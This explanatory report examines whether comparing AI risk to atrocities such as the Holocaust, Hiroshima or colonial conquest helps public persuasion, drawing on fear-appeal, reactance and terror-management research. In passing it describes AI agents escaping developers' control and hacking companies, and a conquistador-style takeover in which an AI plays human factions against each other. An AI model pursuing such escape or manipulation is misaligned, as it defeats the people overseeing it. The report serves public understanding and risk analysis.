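# Do Historical Atrocity Analogies Help or Harm Public Communication About AI Risk?

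## What the comparisons are and what would count as helping

A historical atrocity analogy compares a present or future danger to a past event in which people deliberately killed or brutalised others on a large scale. Campaigners on many subjects have used such comparisons, and so now do some of the people who warn about AI existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some people in the AI industry share this concern. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

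People who hold this view usually want AI safeguards such as testing, incident reporting, licensing, and perhaps a pause in development. These safeguards need political support, and people disagree about whether historical comparisons help build it. A reference to Hiroshima or the Holocaust might make an abstract danger feel real, but it might also seem exaggerated or offensive, or mislead listeners about how AI could do harm.

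As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested which of these happens by putting an atrocity analogy into a message about AI and measuring its effect on readers. Any answer has to rely on research into other frightening messages and other historical comparisons. How far that research applies here depends on distinguishing between a few similar things.

### What counts as an atrocity analogy

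Every analogy has a source, the past event it draws on, and a target, the present matter the speaker wants to explain. The source of an atrocity analogy must be a real event in which people deliberately caused harm. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki therefore qualify, whether or not they were justified.

A catastrophe comparison is broader because it can draw on any disaster, such as a pandemic or a reactor accident, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The best-known example in the AI debate is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. A nuclear war would be deliberate,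 but the signatories pointed to no past event, perpetrator or victims. If they had written "Hiroshima" instead of "nuclear war", the sentence would have contained an atrocity analogy, and readers might well have argued about Hiroshima.

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a serious threat to the audience, and it doesn't need to refer to history. For example, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) opens with incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their developers' control during tests and hacked outside companies. Its subheading is "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Futrelle compares the incidents to a cockroach infestation, which is an analogy but not a historical one.

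Someone who calls AI development "genocide" or "an atrocity" without naming a past event is making an accusation without a comparison. A listener can dispute whether the word fits, but can't ask which features of 1945 or 1519 are supposed to recur.

These differences limit what one can infer from the existing evidence. A trial of frightening messages about flu is evidence about fear appeals in general, and an atrocity analogy is partly a fear appeal. But an atrocity also has culprits and victims, so a listener who hears AI compared to one may start wondering who is playing which role, and the flu trial provides no evidence about that effect.

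### Examples from the AI debate

The clearest detailed example compares AI takeover to colonial conquest. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small AI could plausibly seize power from a much larger human world. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatan in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he and his local allies took the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Europeans.

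Kokotajlo tries to explain how these surprisingly small forces succeeded. Their technology was better, but not by enough to decide the outcome. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Kokotajlo guesses that they had more experience of conquest, and so better strategy and diplomacy, which let them recruit local allies and turn factions against each other. An AI with a similarly modest advantage might do the same, perhaps by advising one group of humans against another until it became the real ruler.

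Kokotajlo acknowledged not being a historian and said the cases prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The suffering of the conquered plays little part in the argument, which uses the atrocity to show how harm could happen. The conquistadors represent the AI, and the reader is on the side of the Aztecs.

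Nuclear comparisons are far more common, but most are not atrocity analogies. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The works fall into four areas: the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. None of these is about the people the bombs killed. Writers borrow the inspection agency, the arms-control treaty and the logic of deterrence. Hatz argues that such borrowing can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly, because it supplies concepts, shows which policies would fail, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. That is a reasonable defence of the analogy as a tool for policy researchers, but it is not evidence of how a general audience responds to a photograph of Hiroshima.

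*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Hiroshima with an AI takeover. It argues that the 1983 film *The Day After* could move the public on nuclear war because people had seen images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many still remembered the bombing of the Second World War. An AI takeover has no such precedent. Borrowing those images would give the danger a scale that people can picture, but if their force came from living memory of bombed cities, it is unclear how much of it would transfer to a different technology and a generation without that memory.

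No prominent figure or organisation in the AI debate appears to have built a public warning on the Holocaust. The comparisons that do exist come from less prominent people. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (26 June 2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, urged people to say what they believe about the danger loudly and often. He reasoned that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the claim teaches them to treat it as shameful. Comments on the essay at LessWrong, an online forum where many AI-risk researchers write, went much further.

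Some comparisons are meant to condemn the people building AI. One commenter called for people to stigmatise those who lead, fund and work in the AI industry as evil, and cited the campaigns against slavery and landmines as proof that stigma works. The discussion then turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. A participant took up a phrase about "careerism without moral evaluation" of the consequences of one's work, applied it to many employees of leading AI companies, and added: "The comparisons invite themselves, frankly." Someone else cited the Nuremberg trials as a precedent for prosecuting AI company staff for acts that were legal at the time.

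The replies are about the closest thing to a field observation of how people react to such a comparison. A participant who works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, took the risk seriously and was willing to talk to people who disagreed, but wrote, "I do draw the line at people making Nazi comparisons." Another, with no evident sympathy for the companies, thought that talk of evil would cloud people's thinking when the subject needs clarity. This commenter considered the bare label more accurate, and preferred to say that the staff were probably "committing a great atrocity". A third suggested different villains, Thomas Midgley, who insisted that his leaded petrol was safe despite evidence that it wasn't, and Edward Teller, whom the commenter took to be simply fascinated by engineering ever larger hydrogen bombs. Neither example requires a wish to kill anyone,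 so the accusation changes from murder to recklessness.

I would not put much weight on one thread among forum regulars, and neither should anyone planning a campaign.

The thread shows that the comparison can alienate a listener who already accepts the risk, but not how often that happens or whether it happens outside the forum.

One participant in the same discussion used history in a rarer way, to condemn people who hesitate to act. The participant objected to judging AI by "normal standards of risk management", and thought it as silly as Britain or the United States invoking such standards when they debated whether to join the Second World War. This is a borderline case because the comparison is to a decision about a war, not to a massacre.

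Speakers use these comparisons to show scale, to show how harm could happen, to condemn inaction, or to condemn the people building AI, and their purpose affects whom they accuse. Kokotajlo's conquistador comparison is not an insult to anyone alive, whereas speakers who use the Eichmann comparison accuse identifiable people, along with their friends and anyone who likes their products. The Eichmann comparison would probably cause more resentment, though that is a guess until someone measures it.

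### What a speaker might want from the comparison

"Helping" is ambiguous too. A speaker may want to get attention, raise perceived risk, gain credibility, build support for AI safeguards, prompt action, or give people an accurate understanding of the danger. A message can advance one of these goals and set back another.

Attention is the easiest outcome to achieve and probably the least informative. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the 2023 extinction statement the most successful effort of its kind at capturing public and media attention, but they found little strong evidence that it increased public interest in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicide. Search volume is a crude measure, since people can support a rule without looking it up, and Trippenbach and colleagues are arguing for campaigns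 about everyday harms. Still, these caveats are unlikely to fully explain the gap between coverage and public engagement.

A warning that gets attention can also raise doubts about the speaker. Hubinger's warning made news in September 2026, but Axios reported that many people cast it as a gaffe or fear marketing. An atrocity analogy could plausibly increase both the attention and the doubts, because it is more quotable and easier to call manipulative.

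People who perceive a risk may also fail to act because they feel powerless. A newcomer to the LessWrong discussion, a biomedicine graduate who had followed the subject since 2023, described how ordinary people engage with a light post about AI risk and then lose heart because they see no way to influence anything. Such a person might score high on a survey question about danger and never write to a legislator. Support for safeguards falls somewhere between perceiving a risk and acting on it, and its meaning depends on the question. Backing a particular licensing law, or ranking AI above housing and health care, takes more commitment than approving of "regulation", which takes none.

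Accurate understanding is the outcome campaigners are most likely to forget. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films such as *The Terminator* give audiences a way to imagine losing control of AI, but also a distorted idea of what the systems can do. An atrocity analogy could similarly lead a reader to conclude that AI is dangerous only if it hates people. The reader might then support safeguards against hatred that would do nothing about a system that pursues a goal without regard for people.

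A campaign for safeguards ultimately needs support and action, and attention is only a means to them. Credibility matters in the longer term, because campaigners will still need people to believe them next year. Effects also vary by audience, so a comparison that rallies existing supporters may repel the company employees whose cooperation a safety rule would require.

### How to read an experiment

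A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the texts. A message test asks people to rank or rate messages, usually without a comparison group that saw none. It can show which message people prefer, but people may prefer a message that doesn't persuade them.

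The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) illustrates the method. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material, and then answered again. Most of the packets differed in whether they described AI systems in human terms. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks, mainly to check that a single reading session could shift opinions measurably. This packet is fairly close to the subject of this report, but even a large shift after reading it would not show what one historical comparison adds to a warning.

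To isolate the effect of an atrocity analogy, researchers would need three versions of a text that differ only in the comparison: one with Hiroshima, one with a pandemic, and one with neither. Comparing readers' responses to the Hiroshima version with their responses to the plain version would show the effect of the analogy, and comparing them with responses to the pandemic version would show whether an atrocity has an effect that an ordinary disaster doesn't.

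Researchers often report such gaps in percentage points. Suppose 50% of people who read the plain text support a licensing law, compared with 54% of those who read the Hiroshima text. The effect is 4 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 8%. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 2,500 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2.8 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 4-point gap.

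When the answers lie on a scale, researchers often use a standardised effect size, which lets them compare studies that asked different questions. The most common version, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

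If average concern is 4.6 on a seven-point scale in one group and 4.3 in the other, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.2. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A *d* of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen reader from the first group has about a 56% chance of being more concerned than one from the second, where 50% would mean no difference. A small effect can still matter if it outlasts the survey and the message reaches millions of people.

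An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose the Hiroshima text raises support by 10 points among people who already fear AI and lowers it by 10 points among people who don't. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who reported only the average would miss both the help and the harm.

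## What theories of persuasion predict about frightening messages

Researchers have studied frightening messages since the early 1950s and still disagree about when they work. Three theories are relevant to atrocity analogies. The extended parallel process model describes how people respond to a threat, reactance theory how they respond to pressure, and terror management theory how they respond to reminders of death. Most of the experiments behind these theories concern personal health or patriotic feeling, so applying the theories to AI takes some guesswork.

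### Fear, and whether anything can be done

The extended parallel process model grew out of protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. Rogers assumed that people who receive a warning consider how bad the harm would be, how likely it is to reach them, whether the recommended response would prevent it (response efficacy), and whether they could carry out that response (self-efficacy). The last two judgments together make up efficacy. When the danger looks serious and the response looks workable, people become motivated to protect themselves.

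Rogers's theory explains why warnings work better than it explains why they fail. Some frightened people ignore the remedy, insist that the danger is exaggerated, or get angry with whoever raised it. In 1970, Howard Leventhal suggested that people facing a threat may try to control either the danger or their own fear. The communication researcher Kim Witte later combined this idea with Rogers's. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) argued that judgments about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear itself leads them to reject it.

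In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) proposes that people first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, which is whether anything they can do would help. Someone who feels at risk of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it. Someone who feels at risk but thinks it is too late will try to manage the fear, perhaps by refusing to think about cancer, deciding that the warning is overblown, or resenting it as manipulation. Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only their fear. If the message offers no remedy, they rely on what they already believe about their chances.

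Witte called the place where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point, and proposed a formula for finding it:

$$D = z_{\text{efficacy}} - z_{\text{threat}}$$

Each *z* is a person's questionnaire score, rescaled to show how far it lies above or below the sample's average. A positive *D* predicts action, and a negative *D* predicts avoidance or denial. Witte illustrated this with raw totals on scales that run from 4 to 28. A person who scores 22 on threat and 7 on efficacy has a *D* of −15 and is predicted to turn away. If the efficacy score were 23 instead, *D* would be +1 and the person would be predicted to act. For people with moderate efficacy, more fear helps up to a point, and then they suddenly give up.

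Witte's own evidence for the formula was thin. In a pilot study, 40 students read an AIDS-prevention message and answered questions about it. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them could easily have been chance. Because Witte grouped the students by their answers instead of randomly assigning them to different levels of efficacy, other differences between the groups could explain the result. The formula also compares people with their own sample's average, so the average *D* is always zero. The formula can therefore identify the more discouraged members of an audience, but it can't show whether a message has discouraged the audience as a whole.

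Under the model, communicators sometimes need to arouse fear. Witte's example of a warning that failed because people weren't afraid enough concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In 1988 the US government advised about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but most people assumed that their own homes were fine and did little. If the public regards AI extinction as it regarded radon, a sensible proposal for safety testing will make no progress until people feel threatened, and a comparison with Hiroshima might make them feel that way.

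It is less clear which part of the threat the comparison would raise. Witte found that nearly everyone already rated AIDS as extremely serious, which made the usual severity question useless. Participants instead ranked death from AIDS against drowning, burning and torture. Similarly, a reader who accepts that AI could kill everyone can hardly rate the outcome as worse after hearing about Hiroshima. The comparison would have to make the danger seem more likely or easier to picture, and a past bombing is weak evidence of how likely an AI takeover is.

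Efficacy is also harder to supply for AI than for skin cancer. People can protect themselves from skin cancer by wearing sunscreen, but the available responses to a loss of control over AI are collective, such as supporting a law. Someone may be able to call a legislator but doubt that the call will change anything, so a campaign that only names a safeguard provides less efficacy than it may seem to. Witte's discussion of the Chernobyl accident suggests that people want to know how they can be protected. European authorities responded to the accident by assuring the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

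### Resistance to pressure

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966, applies even when no one is afraid. Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do or think certain things, and that they try to restore a freedom when someone threatens it. They may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or disparage the person who issued the demand.

Bessarabova (2010), in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*, describes a 1992 experiment in which women chose between two potential dates whom a comparison group had rated as equally attractive. With no prompting, 56% chose candidate A. When the experimenter remarked that A seemed cute, 86% did. When the experimenter told them they had to pick A, only 14% did. This is called a boomerang effect, in which pressure moves people away from the position it favours. But the women had only two options, so anyone who wanted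 to resist had to choose B. Bessarabova notes that studies with a graded scale sometimes find only that pressure makes a message less persuasive. Most AI surveys measure degrees of support, so a badly judged atrocity analogy may be more likely to fail to persuade people than to turn them into opponents.

Brehm thought that researchers could only infer reactance from behaviour. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to measure it. They gave people forceful or mild messages about flossing or binge drinking, asked how angry they felt, and had them list their thoughts. They then compared models of reactance as anger, as critical thoughts, as two separate reactions, and as a blend of both, and found that the blend fitted best. Later researchers have mostly adopted this definition, and meta-analyses such as *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) confirm that controlling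 language modestly raises both components.

An atrocity comparison can have this effect without the word "must", because its moral force can imply that only one response is decent. If AI development resembles the approach to a genocide, the reader is either resisting it or standing by, and asking for more evidence starts to sound like collaboration. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) tested a much milder version of this choice in climate advertising. One image showed cars belching black smoke, marked with a cross, beside a train in a green landscape, marked with a tick. Viewers felt that this contrast threatened their freedom more than a single image did, and they found it less persuasive. An angry face had a similar effect compared with a happy one. Choosing a train over a car is very different from choosing sides in a genocide, but the atrocity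 comparison presumably puts more pressure on the reader.

Blame is another likely trigger, and the evidence for it is more direct. Kim, Levine and Allen (2017) compared threats to freedom with personal insults and poor arguments. All three produced the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts. The threats and poor arguments made people resist the message, but the insult produced a boomerang effect, moving people further from the position the message advocated. Readers told that people who use or build AI resemble Eichmann's colleagues may well take it as an insult.

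These results also mean that a reader may be angry simply because the analogy seems bad, not because a freedom seems threatened. *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, a dissertation about drinking-age messages, separates the two reactions. Its experiments traced counter-arguments to weak reasoning, and traced negative thoughts that rebutted nothing to a perceived threat to freedom. Revising a message to sound gentler therefore won't satisfy someone who objects that nobody is aiming AI at a city. Someone who objects to being lectured will still object if the analogy is made more accurate.

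Reactance can also help a campaign. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Florida anti-smoking campaign that portrayed cigarettes as manipulative, so that young people could assert their independence by not smoking. Campaigners on AI risk could similarly say that a few companies are gambling with everyone's future without asking. An atrocity comparison might support that message if it casts readers as potential victims, as Kokotajlo's comparison with the conquistadors does, and leaves them free to draw their own conclusions.

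Two findings complicate this prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues report that controlling messages provoked more reactance than supportive ones in people who felt safe and certain, while people who felt uncertain reacted much the same to both. A frightening opening might therefore reduce resistance to the demand that follows. Bessarabova measured reactance immediately, after one minute and after two minutes, and the results suggested that it may fade. A survey taken straight after an offensive comparison could therefore exaggerate the lasting damage. Even if reactance fades, though, readers may still distrust the speaker.

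### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues introduced in 1986, the knowledge that they will die would terrify people if they had no protection from it. They find this protection in a culture that will outlast them and in the self-esteem they gain from meeting its standards. The theory distinguishes two kinds of defence, which *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* illustrates with examples from the pandemic. When people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away, for instance by turning off a report on death tolls, or deny that they are vulnerable. When they are no longer aware of the thought but it remains active, they defend their worldview by favouring people who share it and punishing people who attack it.

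Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to explain why extinction warnings have not mobilised the public. They argue that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers these defences directly, so most people notice it and then dismiss it. They even suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with such a message. If they are right, an atrocity comparison should make things worse, because it adds reminders of real deaths to a warning about an imagined catastrophe.

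The cited support is indirect, consisting of the theory's founding papers, research on people's reluctance to talk about death (in cancer care, for example), and a study of advertising in which reminders of death made people cling to their existing views. None of this shows that people dismiss AI warnings because the warnings make them think about their own deaths. They might instead find the warnings implausible.

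The evidence for worldview defence has also weakened considerably. In the classic experiment, participants write about their own death or a neutral topic, spend a few minutes on a distracting task, and then rate an essay that criticises their country. Those who wrote about death are supposed to judge the essay's author more harshly. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) recount in *Not so terrifying after all?* that an influential analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of .35 for the effect of death reminders (a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.8).

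Larger and more careful studies have not found anything like it. The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* repeated one of the best-known experiments in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. The effect was about 0.07 on a scale like Cohen's *d*, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped design, but this made no clear difference. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalyzed the data using different statistical choices, and most of the results counted against the effect. Treger and colleagues tried to extend the classic finding in five studies and could not reproduce it in any of them.

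One of those five studies is unusually relevant to AI risk because some participants wrote about the end of the world, in which all humanity ceases to exist. The researchers expected this to provoke as much defence as thoughts of one's own death. But ordinary death reminders had no reliable effect, so the study had no effect to compare it with.

One of two ways to rescue the theory is to say that its effects depend on which social norm people have in mind, so that a death reminder makes them more generous when generosity is the norm. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, gathered 64 results relevant to this idea and found an average effect of 0.34. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

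The other is to say that the reminders in the experiments are too weak. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a study in 22 laboratories with more than 3,400 students, who wrote about either death or dental pain. They then completed fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Six of the fragments had a possible death-related answer, and the students who had written about death gave an average of 0.17 more such answers than those who had written about dental pain. These exercises barely put death on people's minds, and Rife and colleagues suggest that this could explain why worldview defence fails to appear. A warning about extinction might be a stronger reminder, but it is also a blunt one, and Treger and colleagues point to earlier research in which blunt or rational reminders worked less well than subtle ones.

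The failed replications mostly concern worldview defence, so they do not refute all of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. They did not test its central prediction, that people will avoid or deny the danger, which comes from the theory's account of conscious thoughts of death. But Witte's model also predicts this when people see no remedy, so the prediction is hardly distinctive. And a reminder of death can't be enough by itself to make people turn away, since Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a success. If memories of bombed cities made the difference, then people can face a message about mass death when something else in it connects with them.

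### One warning in three versions

An example makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose a campaign starts with this invented text: "AI companies are racing to build systems they may not be able to control. Some of their own researchers think the result could be human extinction." The campaign then tries three additions.

- **Comparison alone:** "The last race like this one ended in the burning of Hiroshima."
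- **Comparison and safeguard:** The Hiroshima sentence, followed by: "A bill before the legislature would require independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. The vote is close, and calls from voters have already changed two members' minds."
- **Comparison and accusation:** The Hiroshima sentence, followed by: "The engineers know this and carry on, and anyone who looks away is helping them."

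| Version | Extended parallel process model | Reactance theory | Terror management theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | Helps readers who felt little threat but think something can be done; discourages those who feel helpless | Little effect, unless readers feel manipulated | Readers avoid the subject or deny that it concerns them |
| Comparison and safeguard | More support, if readers believe that the bill would work | Little effect if the text leaves the choice to readers; resistance if they dislike the restriction | Much the same avoidance, because the reminder of death remains |
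| Comparison and accusation | Similar to the comparison alone, since blame is not a remedy | Anger and counter-argument, perhaps a boomerang | Avoidance, plus hostility from readers whose worldview the text attacks |

Witte's raw scores show how the same sentence could help with one reader and harm with another. Suppose that after the plain text a reader scores 18 on threat and 20 on efficacy. Subtracting threat from efficacy gives +2. The Hiroshima sentence raises the threat score to 23, the result drops to −3, and the reader gives up. If the bill then raises efficacy to 25, the result returns to +2, and the reader is more alarmed than at the start but willing to act. A second reader also scores 20 on efficacy but only 8 on threat, too low to bother with the subject. If the Hiroshima sentence raises that threat score to 15, this reader goes from indifference to action without any mention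 of a bill. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured how far such a sentence would move either score.

The theories differ most on the effect of including a safeguard, in this case a bill that requires testing. In Witte's model, the bill prevents avoidance. In reactance theory, it could provoke more resistance, because it restricts what companies may sell and what their customers may use, and readers who value that freedom may resent the bill more when the message invokes Hiroshima to justify it. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about extinction messages, the bill should make little difference, because readers will have turned away before they reach it. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by comparing support among people who read the message with and without the bill. Given how poorly the classic terror management findings have replicated, Witte's prediction seems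 more likely to be right, at least for readers with no prior objection to regulation.

Witte's and Brehm's theories also give different reasons to avoid the accusation. Witte treats reactance as one of the ways people manage fear when they feel helpless, so adding the bill to the accusing text should calm the reader's anger. Brehm's theory and the insult experiment suggest that it wouldn't, because the reader is angry about being blamed. The reaction would also depend heavily on whom the reader thinks the text is blaming. A reader who dislikes AI companies might enjoy the attack on the engineers, since only the phrase about "anyone who looks away" accuses the reader.

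Even if the safeguard version did best, its advantage might be due entirely to the bill. Witte's model predicts that a fourth text, with the bill but without Hiroshima, would do just as well among people who already take the danger seriously.

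## Where atrocity analogies fit AI risk and where they mislead

Readers associate the word "Hiroshima" with fear, but also with a story in which scientists built a weapon, a government used it and a city burned. They may apply parts of that story to AI that the speaker did not intend, and whether the comparison misleads them depends largely on which parts they apply.

### How people reason from one case to another

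An analogy starts when someone recalls a past case or hears a speaker mention one. They match parts of that case to parts of the present one, infer that other parts will match too, and ideally check those inferences against what they already know. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) explains that people match things by their roles, whether or not they look alike. Water can stand for electric current, for example, because pressure drives water as voltage drives current. People also prefer matches that link causes to effects over isolated resemblances.

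People are less discerning about which cases come to mind. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to come up with a persuasive analogy for situations that paralleled films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation also looked like it, compared with 30% when the two shared only an underlying plot.

Surface likeness can therefore make a comparison feel apt even when the comparison explains nothing. Kuzmina (2024), in *Dead-end of Argumentation*, collected 21 tweets and news articles that compared the Holocaust to something else, including abortion, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. One tweet attacked the police by noting that Reinhard Heydrich, an architect of the Holocaust, was among the first heads of Interpol. This is memorable but doesn't explain why a police officer today would use violence. Similarly, someone might compare AI researchers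 to the Los Alamos physicists because both groups were brilliant and secretive. It would be more informative to say that both hurried because they feared a rival would finish first, because that fear is a cause that could produce the same effect again.

Shared causes matter most when the speaker is making a prediction. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) describe the reasoning in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*: situation X led to outcome Y, today's situation X′ resembles X, so X′ will lead to a similar outcome, Y′. Since Y′ hasn't happened yet, the speaker has to assume that the causes that led from X to Y are present again.

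The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* discusses the philosopher Mary Hesse's conditions for a sound analogy. Two of them are that the known similarities should be causally connected to the one the speaker infers, and that the present case should share every essential feature of the past one. The causal condition is arguably too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in 12 other respects, none of which had a known causal link to the attraction. But Franklin also called for an experiment to test his prediction. Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction that way, so an analogy about AI depends more on getting the causes right.

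Speakers also have little control over how listeners match the remaining roles. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, asked 122 students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler and to say who everyone else would be. Many couldn't match all the roles. Of the 42 who gave complete, comparable answers, 21 matched Bush to Roosevelt and the United States to itself during World War II, while 13 matched Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only eight mixed these pairings, so most of the 42 interpreted the analogy coherently, but in one of two different ways.

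An audience could split in the same way over AI. Some people might see the AI as Hitler and its developers as the politicians who helped him into office and thought they could control him. Others might see the developers as the Nazis and the AI as only their weapon, so putting it in better hands might seem to solve the problem.

### Four atrocities, four casts

Nobody appears to have asked the public to fill in these roles for AI. The table gives the matches that seem most likely.

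| | Holocaust | Rwandan genocide | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Colonial conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perpetrator** | AI developers, or the AI | People who use AI to kill, or the AI | Whoever builds powerful AI first | The AI |
| **Victims** | Humanity | A persecuted group, or humanity | Humanity, or the losers of a race | Humanity |
| **Bystanders** | Employees, customers and a silent public | Governments that could intervene | Scientists and officials with private doubts | Factions that hope to use the AI against their rivals |
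| **Causal claim that carries over** | People doing ordinary jobs can contribute to enormous harm | Authorities can receive a warning and fail to act | Fear of a rival can drive people to build something dangerous | A small force can overpower a much larger society |
| **Causal claim that doesn't** | Hatred of a group leads to its extermination | Propaganda recruits a population to kill its neighbours | A government decides to use a weapon it controls | People set out to conquer and plunder |
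| **Policy the audience may infer** | Prohibit the work and punish those responsible | Intervene from outside before it is too late | Put the technology under international control, or build it first | Keep AI from gaining power, and don't trust it as an ally |

The Holocaust is a poor analogy for human extinction caused by AI. The Nazis murdered people they had singled out and expected to live on in a Germany without them. An AI that killed everyone would kill its developers and their children too, so the developers have a reason for caution that the Nazis lacked. They may still take the risk out of recklessness or competitive pressure, but neither requires anything like Nazism.

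Comparisons with the Holocaust also imply that anyone who stands by is an accomplice to genocide, a premise Kuzmina takes from earlier research. This makes sense when a bystander knows that a massacre is under way, but much less sense when someone has heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction and thinks that outcome unlikely.

The comparison also fits badly with policies that many campaigners want, such as licensing and incident reporting, because people expect a genocide to be stopped, not regulated. A listener who fully accepts the analogy should want AI development to stop and may see safety testing as collaboration. The analogy therefore suits a speaker who wants a permanent ban, but not one who wants independent tests before a product's release.

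Rwanda better supports the claim that authorities ignore warnings. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and what looked like preparations to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. The genocide began in April and killed more than half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. Two weeks after it started, the Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force to 270.

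But Dallaire's warning was about particular weapons and people, and it came with an obvious first step. A general warning that AI may one day cause extinction lacks that detail and has no obvious first step. The comparison would be closer if an engineer had reported that a specific system was evading its controls, and managers had released it anyway.

Colonial conquest is the closest analogy to AI takeover because the comparison is about power and doesn't depend on hatred. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, so he looks to strategy and diplomacy for the explanation. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. People who expect to use a powerful AI against a rival could likewise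 end up ruled by it.

Cortés also had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Kokotajlo infers from such infighting that AI systems might take over while competing with each other.

The case is weaker because smallpox swept through Mexico during the conquest, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that neither disease nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. But Afonso was only trying to hold strategic ports, so his success doesn't show that invaders could conquer an empire without an epidemic.

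A larger gap in the analogy is that the conquistadors had crossed an ocean in search of wealth and power. Their success shows what a small force with that ambition can do, but it isn't evidence that an AI would have the same ambition, which is what most people who doubt the danger question.

### Whether anyone has to mean it

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. An accident can't be genocide, however many people it kills. Since many AI scenarios involve an accident, or a system whose goals conflict with what people want, critics can fairly say that comparing them to genocide leaves out the intent that defines it.

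The objection applies less well to the other sources. American leaders meant to destroy Hiroshima, but their stated purpose was to end the war. Cortés killed people who stood in the way of his conquest. An AI with the wrong goal might also kill people because they would interfere with that goal, and it could plan this without malice. If "intent" means choosing to kill as a means to something else, some AI takeover scenarios include it.

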